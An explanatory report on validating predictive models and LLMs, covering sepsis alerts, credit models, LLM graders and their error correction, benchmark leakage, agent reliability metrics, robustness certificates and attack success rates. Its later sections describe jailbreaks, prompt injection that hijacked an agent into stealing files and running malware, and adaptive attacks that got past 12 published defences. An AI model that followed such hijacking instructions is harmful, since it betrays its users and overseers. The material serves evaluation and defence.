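The researchers found this fault by comparing the scores with a different outcome, the number of active chronic conditions. Testing on more cases would not have exposed it, because those cases would have been labeled the same way. Validators can make the same kind of comparison wherever a convenient record stands in for the outcome that matters, such as arrests for crimes or managers' ratings for job performance.

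### When nobody sees the outcome

Some outcomes are missing because of the decision the model informed. Suppose a bank's model scores 10,000 applicants, and the bank refuses the 3,000 with the highest forecast risk of default, which averages 20%. A validator can check the forecasts only for the 7,000 who received loans. If the true risk among the refused applicants was 8%, the bank turned away thousands of people who would have repaid, and its records do not show that the forecasts were too high.

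The bank could test the 20% forecast by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it approved 100 and eight defaulted, the 95% interval for the default rate would run from 3.5% to 15%, enough to reject the forecast. The bank would have to accept some losses. A cheaper method is to look up how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but those who found credit elsewhere may have been the safer ones.

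Hospital data have a similar gap because Sepsis-3 counts an infection only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore could not count cases that doctors never treated. If both the doctors and the model missed a patient's sepsis, the results would count that patient as a correct "no alert".

Alerts that staff can see distort the data further. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which helps the patient meet the definition of sepsis and makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version went live, which is somewhat reassuring. Visible alerts can also make a model that predicts transfers to intensive care look less accurate, because an alert that leads staff to prevent a transfer will look like a false alarm. Running the model silently, as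 Dutta and colleagues did, avoids both problems.

### Whether decisions improve

A silent test cannot show whether patients would do better if staff saw the alerts. An accurate alert may change nothing if the doctor already suspects sepsis or has no time to respond. One step towards an answer is to calculate net benefit, which *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning, and Large Language* Models for childhood appendicitis found that studies seldom report:

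$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true alerts}}{n} - w\,\frac{\text{false alerts}}{n}$$

The weight *w* is the harm of a false alert relative to the benefit of a true one. At Hospital B, with 160 true and 980 false alerts among 10,000 patients, a weight of 1/9 gives a net benefit equal to 51 true alerts, and a weight of 1/4 gives a net loss equal to 85 true alerts. The same model is therefore worth using if a false alert takes a nurse two minutes, but perhaps not if it leads to unnecessary antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues found a net benefit for the new sepsis model only where false alerts mattered little.

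Researchers who calculate net benefit still assume that a true alert helps. To test that, they have to compare patients whose clinicians saw alerts with similar patients whose clinicians did not. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) reports mortality of 1.21% after one health system turned on Epic's alerts, compared with the 1.82% expected from models of earlier patients. However, encounters in the data also fell from about 195 a day to 111, so the later patients may have differed in ways those models did not capture.

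*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes an 18% fall in mortality at another health system that used Epic's deterioration score. The alerts there went straight to emergency teams, so the benefit may have come as much from the teams' response as from the score.

A randomised trial gives stronger evidence. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a 2019 trial in which clinicians saw the original model's alerts for 285 emergency patients but not for 313 others. The first group received antibiotics sooner, even though this version performed so poorly in Michigan. But the trial was far too small to detect a realistic effect on deaths. Researchers would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 8%.

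## Scoring the open-ended answers of language models

A bank seldom finds out whether its chatbot explained a mortgage correctly, whereas a hospital usually finds out which patients had sepsis. An LLM's reported failure rate therefore depends on how the validator chooses the questions, runs the model, grades the answers and combines the grades.

### From one question to a score

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot what it would cost to pay off a mortgage two years early. The bank charges 2% of the amount repaid early, but lets customers repay 10% of the balance each year without a fee. The validator writes a rubric, a list of requirements for an acceptable answer. Here, the answer must state the fee and the 10% allowance, and must not include any false statements.

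The validator also has to record the settings, including temperature, which controls how randomly an LLM picks its words, and reasoning effort, which controls how long it works on a problem before answering. For a chatbot already in use, the validator should keep the bank's own settings and safety filters, because customers get those. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because providers process requests in batches. Two providers can also serve the same LLM with different capabilities, so the report should name the provider.

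The validator asks the question five times. If four answers pass and the fifth leaves out the free allowance, the result depends on the rule for combining the runs.

| Rule | This question | 100 questions with the same pattern |
|---|---|---:|
| Average of the five runs | 80% | 80% |
| Most runs pass | Pass | 100% |
| At least one run passes | Pass | 100% |
| Every run passes | Fail | 0% |

The same 500 answers could therefore produce a score of 0%, 80% or 100%. The average is closest to what customers experience, since each usually asks once. The "at least one" rule, which researchers call pass@k for *k* attempts, suits tasks where someone can check several attempts and keep the best, such as writing code that has to pass a test.

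To find out the most an LLM can do, evaluators try different prompts. The International Network recommends that they do this on one set of questions and report results only on another, and it describes using the same questions for both as one of the most common and serious mistakes. The same precaution makes sense for rubrics. If the validator relaxes the rubric after seeing which answers fail, it needs new questions for the final score.

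### Human and model graders

A mortgage adviser could notice that an answer is correct but would mislead a first-time buyer. But advisers are expensive and would need weeks to grade thousands of answers, so validators often use another LLM instead. Software that searches for fixed phrases is even cheaper but can fail badly. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a phrase detector labelled less than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

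LLM graders do much better than that. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But matching human agreement is a fairly low standard here, because choosing the better of two answers is partly a matter of taste. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier evidence that uncertain human labels can make a machine look as good as a person.

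Simple agreement can also be high by chance, especially if most answers are acceptable. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both graders kept their overall pass rates but assigned passes at random. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of how to make audio LLMs refuse harmful requests, compared an LLM grader with people who could not see its labels.

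| | Grader: safe | Grader: unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human: safe | 271 | 43 |
| Human: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The two agreed on 454 of 500 answers, or 90.8%. Chance alone would produce about 51% agreement, so kappa is 0.81, which researchers usually regard as high. Yet the grader wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe answers, or 14%, as unsafe. With the same error rates, it would flag about 14.5% of answers from an LLM that gave unsafe answers only 1% of the time. The problem is hard to see in this sample because more than a third of its answers were unsafe.

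Other graders err in the opposite direction. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the reverse. With one prompt, Fanar missed about 20 violations for every false alarm. Its safety filter also blocked it from grading many of the worst answers, so a validator that dropped the ungraded cases would have made the tested LLM look better. A single agreement figure would hide these problems, so a validation report should give the grader's misses and false alarms separately.

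LLM graders also have some consistent biases:

- When they compare two answers, many favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives a rough size of 5–15%, and swapping the order exposes it.
- They tend to prefer longer answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that recent graders that handle images as well as text were even more prone to this than to the order effect.
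- They favour answers from themselves or related models, by roughly 10–25%. A grader from another company reduces this.

These percentages come from earlier studies and working experience, so a validator would have to measure the effect for its own grader. Length bias probably matters most for the mortgage chatbot, since a grader can easily overlook a missing condition in a long, confident answer.

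LLM graders that are accurate on ordinary answers may not be accurate in hostile tests, in which someone tries to provoke bad behaviour. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked LLM graders against 6,442 answers with human-verified labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average. One reason is that a grader tested on one LLM's answers may be less accurate on another's, which can be phrased differently. These errors can distort attack success rates, the share of hostile attempts that work.

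### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If the validator knows how often the grader errs, it can correct the failure rate. Let sensitivity be the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity the share of acceptable answers that it passes. The grader flags some real failures and some acceptable answers:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity}\times\theta + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\theta)$$

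where *θ* is the true failure rate. Solving for *θ* gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose the grader flags 3% of the chatbot's answers and has a sensitivity of 0.80. The table shows how the corrected rate depends on specificity.

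| Specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 2.5% |
| 0.98 | 1.3% |
| 0.97 | 0% |
| 0.96 | −1.3% (impossible) |

A change of one percentage point in specificity can therefore reduce the estimated failure rate to zero. As with sepsis alerts, false alarms can outnumber real cases when real cases are rare. With a specificity of 0.98, a grader checking 10,000 answers would raise about 197 false alarms and 103 correct ones, and would miss another 26 failures.

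*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used an LLM to count safety violations caused by an agent's stored memories. In 855 cases that a human also checked, the LLM found 161 violations and the human found 81. The LLM caught all 81, but its false alarms raised the measured violation rate from 9.5% to 18.8%.

Validators estimate specificity by having people label a sample of answers, and the sample often needs to be large. If people label 200 answers as acceptable and the grader wrongly flags four of them, the estimate is 0.98, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.95 to 0.995. Even if sensitivity were known exactly, the corrected failure rate could range from zero to about 3.1%. Narrowing the interval to half a percentage point either way would take about 3,000 answers labeled acceptable.

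Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about both the LLM and the grader. They also calculate when a corrected LLM grader gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. By their formula, a grader that correctly judges 98% of good answers and 98% of bad ones helps only if the failure rate is above about 2.2%. For a failure rate of 0.1%, it would have to be right about 99.9% of the time. They tested seven graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two LLMs' answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

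Certification is harder still because the validator has to show that the failure rate is below a threshold. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the threshold for real failures into one for flagged answers, then lower it to allow for uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the grader flags 80% of failures and 2% of acceptable answers. An LLM exactly at the threshold would then have 2.78% of its answers flagged. If the grader scores 10,000 answers, and its accuracy is estimated from 1,000 acceptable answers and 100 failures labelled by people, the allowance is about 0.77 percentage points, so the LLM passes only if no more than about 2.01% of its answers are flagged. Even a flawless LLM would have 2% flagged on average, so it would pass only about half the time.

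The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate for every LLM. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions in mathematics and biology. The test used Youden's *J*, the denominator of the correction formula, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. In biology, one grader had a *J* of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error by about eleven. When Fiedler applied one LLM's correction to both, the result could favour the wrong LLM with high confidence. A validator therefore can't safely reuse a grader's error rates from an earlier model when testing a new one.

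When failures are rare, it is simpler to have people recheck every flagged answer. In the example, they would review 300 answers instead of 10,000 and remove all 197 false alarms. The count of failures among the flagged answers would then come from people instead of the grader, but they would still need to sample the unflagged answers to estimate how many failures the grader missed.

### Whether the test measures what its label promises

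A perfectly graded test may still measure something narrower than its name suggests. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, is supposed to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning". It consists of grade-school word problems, and a program marks an answer correct if the final number matches. An LLM can score well without being able to write a proof, and it gets full credit for a correct number reached by faulty steps. The juggling-ball problem in Kim, Gu and colleagues' study shows that an LLM could also solve most versions of a school problem and still fail those involving two-sevenths.

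*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A good score therefore does not predict how an LLM will handle large numbers, which appear constantly in a bank's accounts.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found weaknesses in almost all of them. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53% offered evidence that the test measured the intended property, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are somewhat rough, because average chance-corrected agreement was only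 0.52 on the 46 papers that two people reviewed. The review covered published research benchmarks, so commercial validators' private test sets may be better or worse.

A validator can check whether a test measures the ability it is named for by comparing scores across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two conditions. Tests of the same ability should rank LLMs similarly (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with tests of something else (discriminant validity). If three mathematics tests correlate no more with one another than with a reading test, they may all be measuring general ability. A validator could similarly check whether a "mortgage advice" score predicts complaints or staff corrections better than a general knowledge test does.

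### Leaked questions and sequestered data

An LLM may also score well because the web text it was trained on included the test questions and their answers. If an LLM would normally get 70% of questions right but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, its score rises to 76%. An LLM with internet access can also raise its score by looking up answers during the test. A validator can cut off that access, but it usually can't search the developer's training data for leaked questions.

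Private test sets help as long as they stay private, but testing an LLM through the developer's API sends the questions to the developer's servers. The validator therefore needs either an agreement that the developer will not store the questions or train on them, or new questions for the next test.

In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that keeps its test data in-house. Outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, and developers volunteer their models for testing. NIST (2026) plans to publish each model's name, scores and measures of uncertainty, and hopes to run hundreds of tests eventually. The programme started with three tests and results from one model.

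AITE is well designed to prevent leaks, but a bank cannot yet learn much about a chatbot from it. NIST describes the first three tasks, on quantum dots, genomics data and video events, as image analysis. According to NIST's *FAQs*, a model's results on these tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, and are not an endorsement. Keeping the questions secret also does not fix a poor grader or a misleading label.

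### Why one success rate is not enough for agents

Validators can often check directly whether an agent completed a task, but agents with the same success rate can behave very differently. An 80% success rate could come from an agent that always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20, or from one that has an 80% chance of solving any task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|
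| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 80% | 33% |

A company could send agent A's 20 problem tasks to staff. With agent B, it would have to check everything.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed twelve metrics to separate cases like these. Their Princeton team first tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), and the published paper covers 15. The team used 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and a second benchmark, τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline.

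| Dimension | Metrics | How the researchers measured them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome; types of action; order of actions; cost and time | Ran each task five times |
| Robustness | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded instructions | Compared success with and without each change |
| Predictability | Calibration; separation of successes from failures; Brier score | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task |
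| Safety | Share of tasks without violations; severity of violations | Had an LLM check the full record against set rules |

Outcome consistency, for example, depends on the success rate *p̂* on each task:

$$\text{outcome consistency} = 1 - \text{average over all tasks of } 4\hat p(1-\hat p)$$

A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Agent A would score 1, and agent B would score 0.36 over many runs. Five runs are too few to measure this accurately, because random agreement makes an agent look more consistent than it is. Over five runs, agent B would average about 0.49, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

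The Brier score is the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). The researchers subtract this score from 1 so that higher is better. An agent that is 90% confident then scores 0.99 on a task if it succeeds and 0.19 if it fails.

Rabanser and colleagues score safety by multiplying the share of tasks with violations by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 10% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.975, as one with high-severity violations in 2.5%. A bank would probably prefer the first agent, so it should ask for both the share of tasks with violations and their average severity. The researchers sensibly leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide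 rare disasters.

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool faults well, but many failed when someone reworded the instructions.

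Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely than older models' did, although on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing failed tasks from successful ones. Newer models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The study also shows how a faulty answer key can distort results. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. Accuracy and calibration were both considerably better on these tasks. Calibration improved because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key marks it wrong. A validator that used all 50 tasks would have counted errors in the benchmark as errors by the agents.

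Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do. The researchers also used only one scaffold (the software that connects an LLM to its tools) per benchmark, and their safety scores depend on an LLM grader. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that agent rankings can change with the choice of tasks and grader. It recommends measuring recoverability for systems that act on the outside world. For a payment agent, that could mean testing whether staff can reverse a wrong transfer.

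### NIST's draft practices

NIST has tried to turn some of these lessons into a standard procedure. On 30 January 2026, it released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of LLMs and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. The document still appears to be a draft, since NIST had announced no final version by early December. The practices are voluntary and intended for third-party evaluators, among others.

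| Stage | Main practices in the draft |
|---|---|
| Choosing the test | Define the purpose of the evaluation and select benchmarks that fit it |
| Running it | Make results comparable, stay close to real use, control costs, document settings, track results and look for bugs |
| Reporting it | Quantify uncertainty, share details of the evaluation, consider results for individual questions, and qualify the claims |

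The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. With transcripts, readers could have answered several questions that Armilla's public summary left open about Accend's risk ratings, such as how much they changed between runs. But releasing transcripts could also expose customers' data and the test questions.

Researchers at Princeton University welcomed the draft but thought it focused too much on capability. The draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, whereas they want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also asked NIST to add tests of whether agents can predict when they are likely to fail. They recommended that reports state whether a person will review the agent's work, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to a clerk who checks each payment but unacceptable if it sends payments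 unsupervised.

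## Testing robustness to changed and hostile inputs

A validator that calls a model "robust" may mean only that its answers stay the same when the inputs contain ordinary noise, such as typing errors. The validator may also mean that the model still performs well in new conditions, such as another country or a recession, or that it resists an opponent who searches for inputs that defeat it. Rabanser and colleagues did not test this last kind of robustness when they reworded their agents' instructions, because they were not trying to make the agents fail. A model can do well on any one of these three and badly on the others, so a buyer needs to know which one the validator tested.

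### Ordinary noise and new conditions

In a perturbation test, the validator changes an input in a way that should not affect the right answer, runs the model again and compares the results. For a credit model, the validator might vary each applicant's income by up to 2% and count how many decisions change.

A test should change inputs by about as much as they vary in real use. If payroll records and tax returns for the same people usually differ by about 2%, a 2% change is realistic. A change of 0.01% would make almost any model look stable. A 30% fall in income ought to raise the forecast risk, so a model that ignored it would be faulty. With text, someone has to check that the altered version still means the same thing. The 19% fall in SkyHive's synonym test is hard to interpret partly because readers don't know how closely the synonyms matched the words that applicants use. Validators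 can reduce this difficulty by reporting results for several sizes of change, so that buyers can find the size closest to the variation in their own data.

A model can give stable answers that are wrong. For example, a model that refuses every applicant would pass every perturbation test. The validator therefore needs to report accuracy as well as the share of answers that change. Suppose that, among 10,000 applications, noise turns 600 correct decisions into wrong ones and 400 wrong decisions into correct ones. Accuracy falls by only two percentage points, but 1,000 applicants get a different decision just because of noise.

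Stable predictions may not be desirable in new conditions, since a credit model that keeps its old forecasts in a recession can be badly wrong. The validator needs cases from the new conditions with known outcomes, such as the records that showed that Epic's original sepsis model performed unevenly across hospitals.

If no such records exist, the validator can reweight the old ones. Suppose 90% of the applicants in the test data are salaried and 10% are self-employed, and a model is wrong about 5% of the first group and 15% of the second. Its overall error rate is 6%. If self-employed people made up 40% of applicants, the rate would be 9%. But this assumes that each group's error rate stays the same, the assumption most likely to fail in a recession.

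### What randomised smoothing proves

Tests with random changes understate the damage an opponent can do, because an opponent picks the most damaging change. If a model adds up *d* weighted inputs, the worst change moves its score about √*d* times as far as typical random noise of the same overall size. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor is about 388.

Researchers have therefore looked for proofs that no small change can alter an answer, whatever the opponent tries. For the simplest models, the proof takes one division. If a credit model approves applicants whose weighted sum *w·x + b* is above zero, the nearest refusal lies at a distance of

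$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

With weights of 3 and 4, ‖*w*‖ is 5, so an applicant with a sum of 10 is two units from refusal. Exact calculations like this take too much time and memory for large neural networks.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave a certification method that works with a network of any size. For example, an insurer might use a model to classify a photograph of a damaged car as "repair" or "write off".

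1. The validator makes many copies of the photograph and adds random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. If values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), a *σ* of 0.5 makes the copies very grainy.
2. It runs the original model on each copy and counts the answers. The most common answer becomes the output of a new, "smoothed" model.
3. On a fresh batch of copies, it calculates a lower confidence bound *p* on the probability that the original model gives that answer. If all 299 copies in the batch produce "write off", *p* is 0.99 at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for a clean test run.
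4. It calculates the radius within which the smoothed model's answer cannot change:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the mean, that has a share *p* of the curve's area below it. For *p* = 0.99 it is 2.33, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof depends on what happens to the noisy copies when an opponent alters the photograph. They form the same cloud of points as before, shifted by the size of the alteration, *δ*. The validator knows only that the model answers "write off" on at least 99% of the original cloud. In the worst case, the other 1% lies together at the edge towards which the opponent is pushing, behind a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. The shift brings the centre closer to that boundary, so the share of "write off" answers is still at least

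$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

For an alteration of size 0.5, the majority's guaranteed share is 91%. At size 1.16 it falls to 50%, and the majority could flip. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from *p* alone.

A radius of 1.16 is small for a photograph. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so spreading 1.16 evenly over 150,528 values changes each by 0.003, or about three-quarters of a level on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. An attacker who changed every value by one level, which nobody would notice, would exceed the certified radius. Changes concentrated in fewer pixels can be more visible. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1.0 allows changes of 25 levels to 100 pixels or eight levels to 1,000.

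They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A photograph counted as certified at a given radius only if the smoothed model classified it correctly and the proof extended to that radius.

| Radius | Noise *σ* | Correct on unaltered photographs | Correct and certified |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
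| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the photographs harder to recognise. Using more copies increases the radius only slowly. At a *σ* of 0.5, the radius is 1.16 if all 299 copies give the same answer, and would be about 2.0 if 100,000 copies did.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, so an insurer that runs the original model once per photograph to save money has no guarantee. Each certificate covers one photograph, and only changes to its pixel values that stay within the radius. Rotating the picture slightly usually changes those values by far more than that.

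The proof doesn't show that the answer is right, either. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a model which gives every image the same answer would earn a certificate for all of them. An image that an attacker has already altered can also earn one, and the certificate then protects the wrong answer. A claims department would therefore still need to check where its photographs came from. Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers who can see the certificates learn where to search, and that customers who trust the word "guarantee" may drop their other protections. The mathematics is sound, but they object to how people present and use the proofs.

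### Certificates for language models

The proof does not carry over easily to text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that an LLM chooses from a fixed vocabulary, so there is no obvious way to add bell-curve noise to a word. The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. A paraphrase can replace every word of "you may repay 10% without a fee" and keep its meaning, while inserting "not" reverses it. A certificate covering changes of up to three words would therefore include the reversal but not the paraphrase.

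Agents that use tools are even harder to certify. An attacker who controls a web page can write as much of it as they like, so their changes need not stay within a small radius. The agent's first action also affects what it reads next, so a proof about one answer does not cover the whole sequence of actions.

Researchers have adapted smoothing to text by deleting or replacing words at random instead of adding noise. *CluCERT* (2025) reports that smoothing has had limited use on text so far, and that large-scale certification takes a lot of computation because the LLM must be run so many times. For LLMs that also accept images, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies robustness to changes in the image but not in the text. According to that paper, smoothing usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input.

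SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get an LLM to ignore its safety rules), runs several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once enough of its characters change. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) observe that this rarely holds, and assume instead that the altered attack still works with some small probability. This is more realistic, but they estimate the probability from known attacks, so the new guarantee is weaker than the one for photographs, which also holds against attacks not yet invented.

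Other certificates bound how often an LLM produces harmful text. Nobody can calculate the exact rate by listing every possible answer, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words or word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of 100 fragments. Ordinary sampling usually finds no harmful answer in a well-trained LLM, which leaves the lower bound at zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that obtains a higher lower bound by steering the LLM towards harmful answers while keeping the calculation valid. This bound can prove that an LLM is unsafe on some prompt, but not that it is safe.

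The limits can also be too far apart to be of much use. *Lumos* (2025) reports them for ten prompts, each tested with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks. For one small LLM, Llama-3.2-3B, the median lower and upper limits on the probability of a safe answer were 0.57 and 1.00. The limits were more informative when a model did badly. Another small LLM, Qwen3-4B, had an upper limit of 0.21 on three of the prompts, so at least 79% of its answers to them were unsafe.

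*BEAVER* (2025) combines exact limits for each prompt with a statistical limit over a sample of 300 prompts per task. In one task, a prompt counted as risky if the LLM had more than a 10% chance of revealing an address from a leaked set of Enron emails. The intervals for the five LLMs overlapped, so the test could not show which one leaked least. The statistical limit also covers only prompts like those in the sample.

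*C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a high-confidence upper limit on the risk for a given set of generation settings, which is the kind of result a buyer would want. However, it relies on a separate guardrail model to classify text as safe or unsafe. If the guardrail misses a harmful answer, the certified risk doesn't include it.

Certificates for agents cover single steps. *CAGE* (2026) addresses whether an agent should be authorised to act when a tool's reply is uncertain. It also cites ToolCert, which gives a lower bound on how often an agent picks the right tool when an attacker writes misleading tool descriptions. This bound covers only the choice of tool, so an agent could pick the right payment tool and still send the money to the wrong account.

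### How the attack determines the success rate

Because proofs cover so little, validators mostly test LLMs by attacking them. They report an attack success rate, the share of hostile attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour under a stated attack budget. The budget includes the number of attempts, and it can change the result completely. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

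$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Attempts | Each succeeds 0.1% of the time | Each succeeds 1% of the time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 392 | 32% | 98% |

The last row comes from a real comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival's. That study sampled 392 answers per request for its own attack and counted a success if the highest-scoring one was harmful, but sampled only one answer per request for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues then put 160 requests from another study to an older LLM, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, without any attack. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks in the study that supplied the requests had scored 88%, although with a different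 grader.

The formula assumes that every request is equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that an LLM always complies with one forbidden request in 100 and always refuses the rest. The success rate is then 1% whether an attacker tries each request once or 100 times. Real systems fall between these two cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tried to hijack an agent into carrying out five malicious tasks. According to CAISI's *Technical Blog* from January 2025, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, five attempts would have reached 98%, so the agent must have resisted some tasks much more consistently than others.

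That average also combined tasks of very different severity, ranging from emailing an untrusted recipient a harmless message to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Downloading and running a malicious program, which could let an attacker do almost anything else, was among the tasks that succeeded more often. A bank would therefore want the success rate for each task.

The attacker's skill mattered even more than the number of attempts. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant LLMs, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this LLM and tested them on tasks they had not used during development. The best new attack succeeded against the same agent 81% of the time.

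The choice of requests also affects the result. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities and found that complying would clearly break the developer's policy in only one case. Seven requests were borderline and two were harmless. An LLM that correctly answered the two harmless requests would have looked less safe as a result.

Grader error can also distort a comparison of attack success rates between systems. In one example, half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the grader judges about 80% of the answers from each correctly. But the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

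### Defences against attackers who adapt

Validators often use a fixed set of known attacks because it takes few resources and is easy to repeat. *Cybersecurity Guardrails* (2025) describes LatticeFlow AI's method for testing guardrails that filter out hostile prompts. The attacks come from a public collection of prompts that people wrote to make an LLM abandon its instructions. In the paper's example, the LLM Qwen 3 32B resisted about 25% of the attacks on its own and about 99% with a guardrail. The firm sensibly also tests ordinary prompts, because a guardrail that blocked everything would score 100% on the attacks. The guardrail in the example wrongly blocked about 1% of the ordinary prompts.

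The 99% shows that the guardrail recognises attacks of a known kind. The method does not include an attacker who studies the guardrail and writes new prompts to get past it. The two scores also measure slightly different things, because the test without the guardrail checks whether the attack changes what the LLM does, while the test with it checks whether the guardrail flags the prompt.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows that testing a defence only against fixed attacks can overstate its robustness. The researchers tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that an LLM reads). Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, spent considerable resources improving them, and got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most.

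The same defences might still have stopped an attacker with less time or skill. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agent safety, concludes that published defences reduce the risk of prompt injection but do not solve the problem. It also notes that researchers tested them on different agents, with different attacks and definitions of success, so a buyer can't just choose the defence with the lowest published attack success rate.

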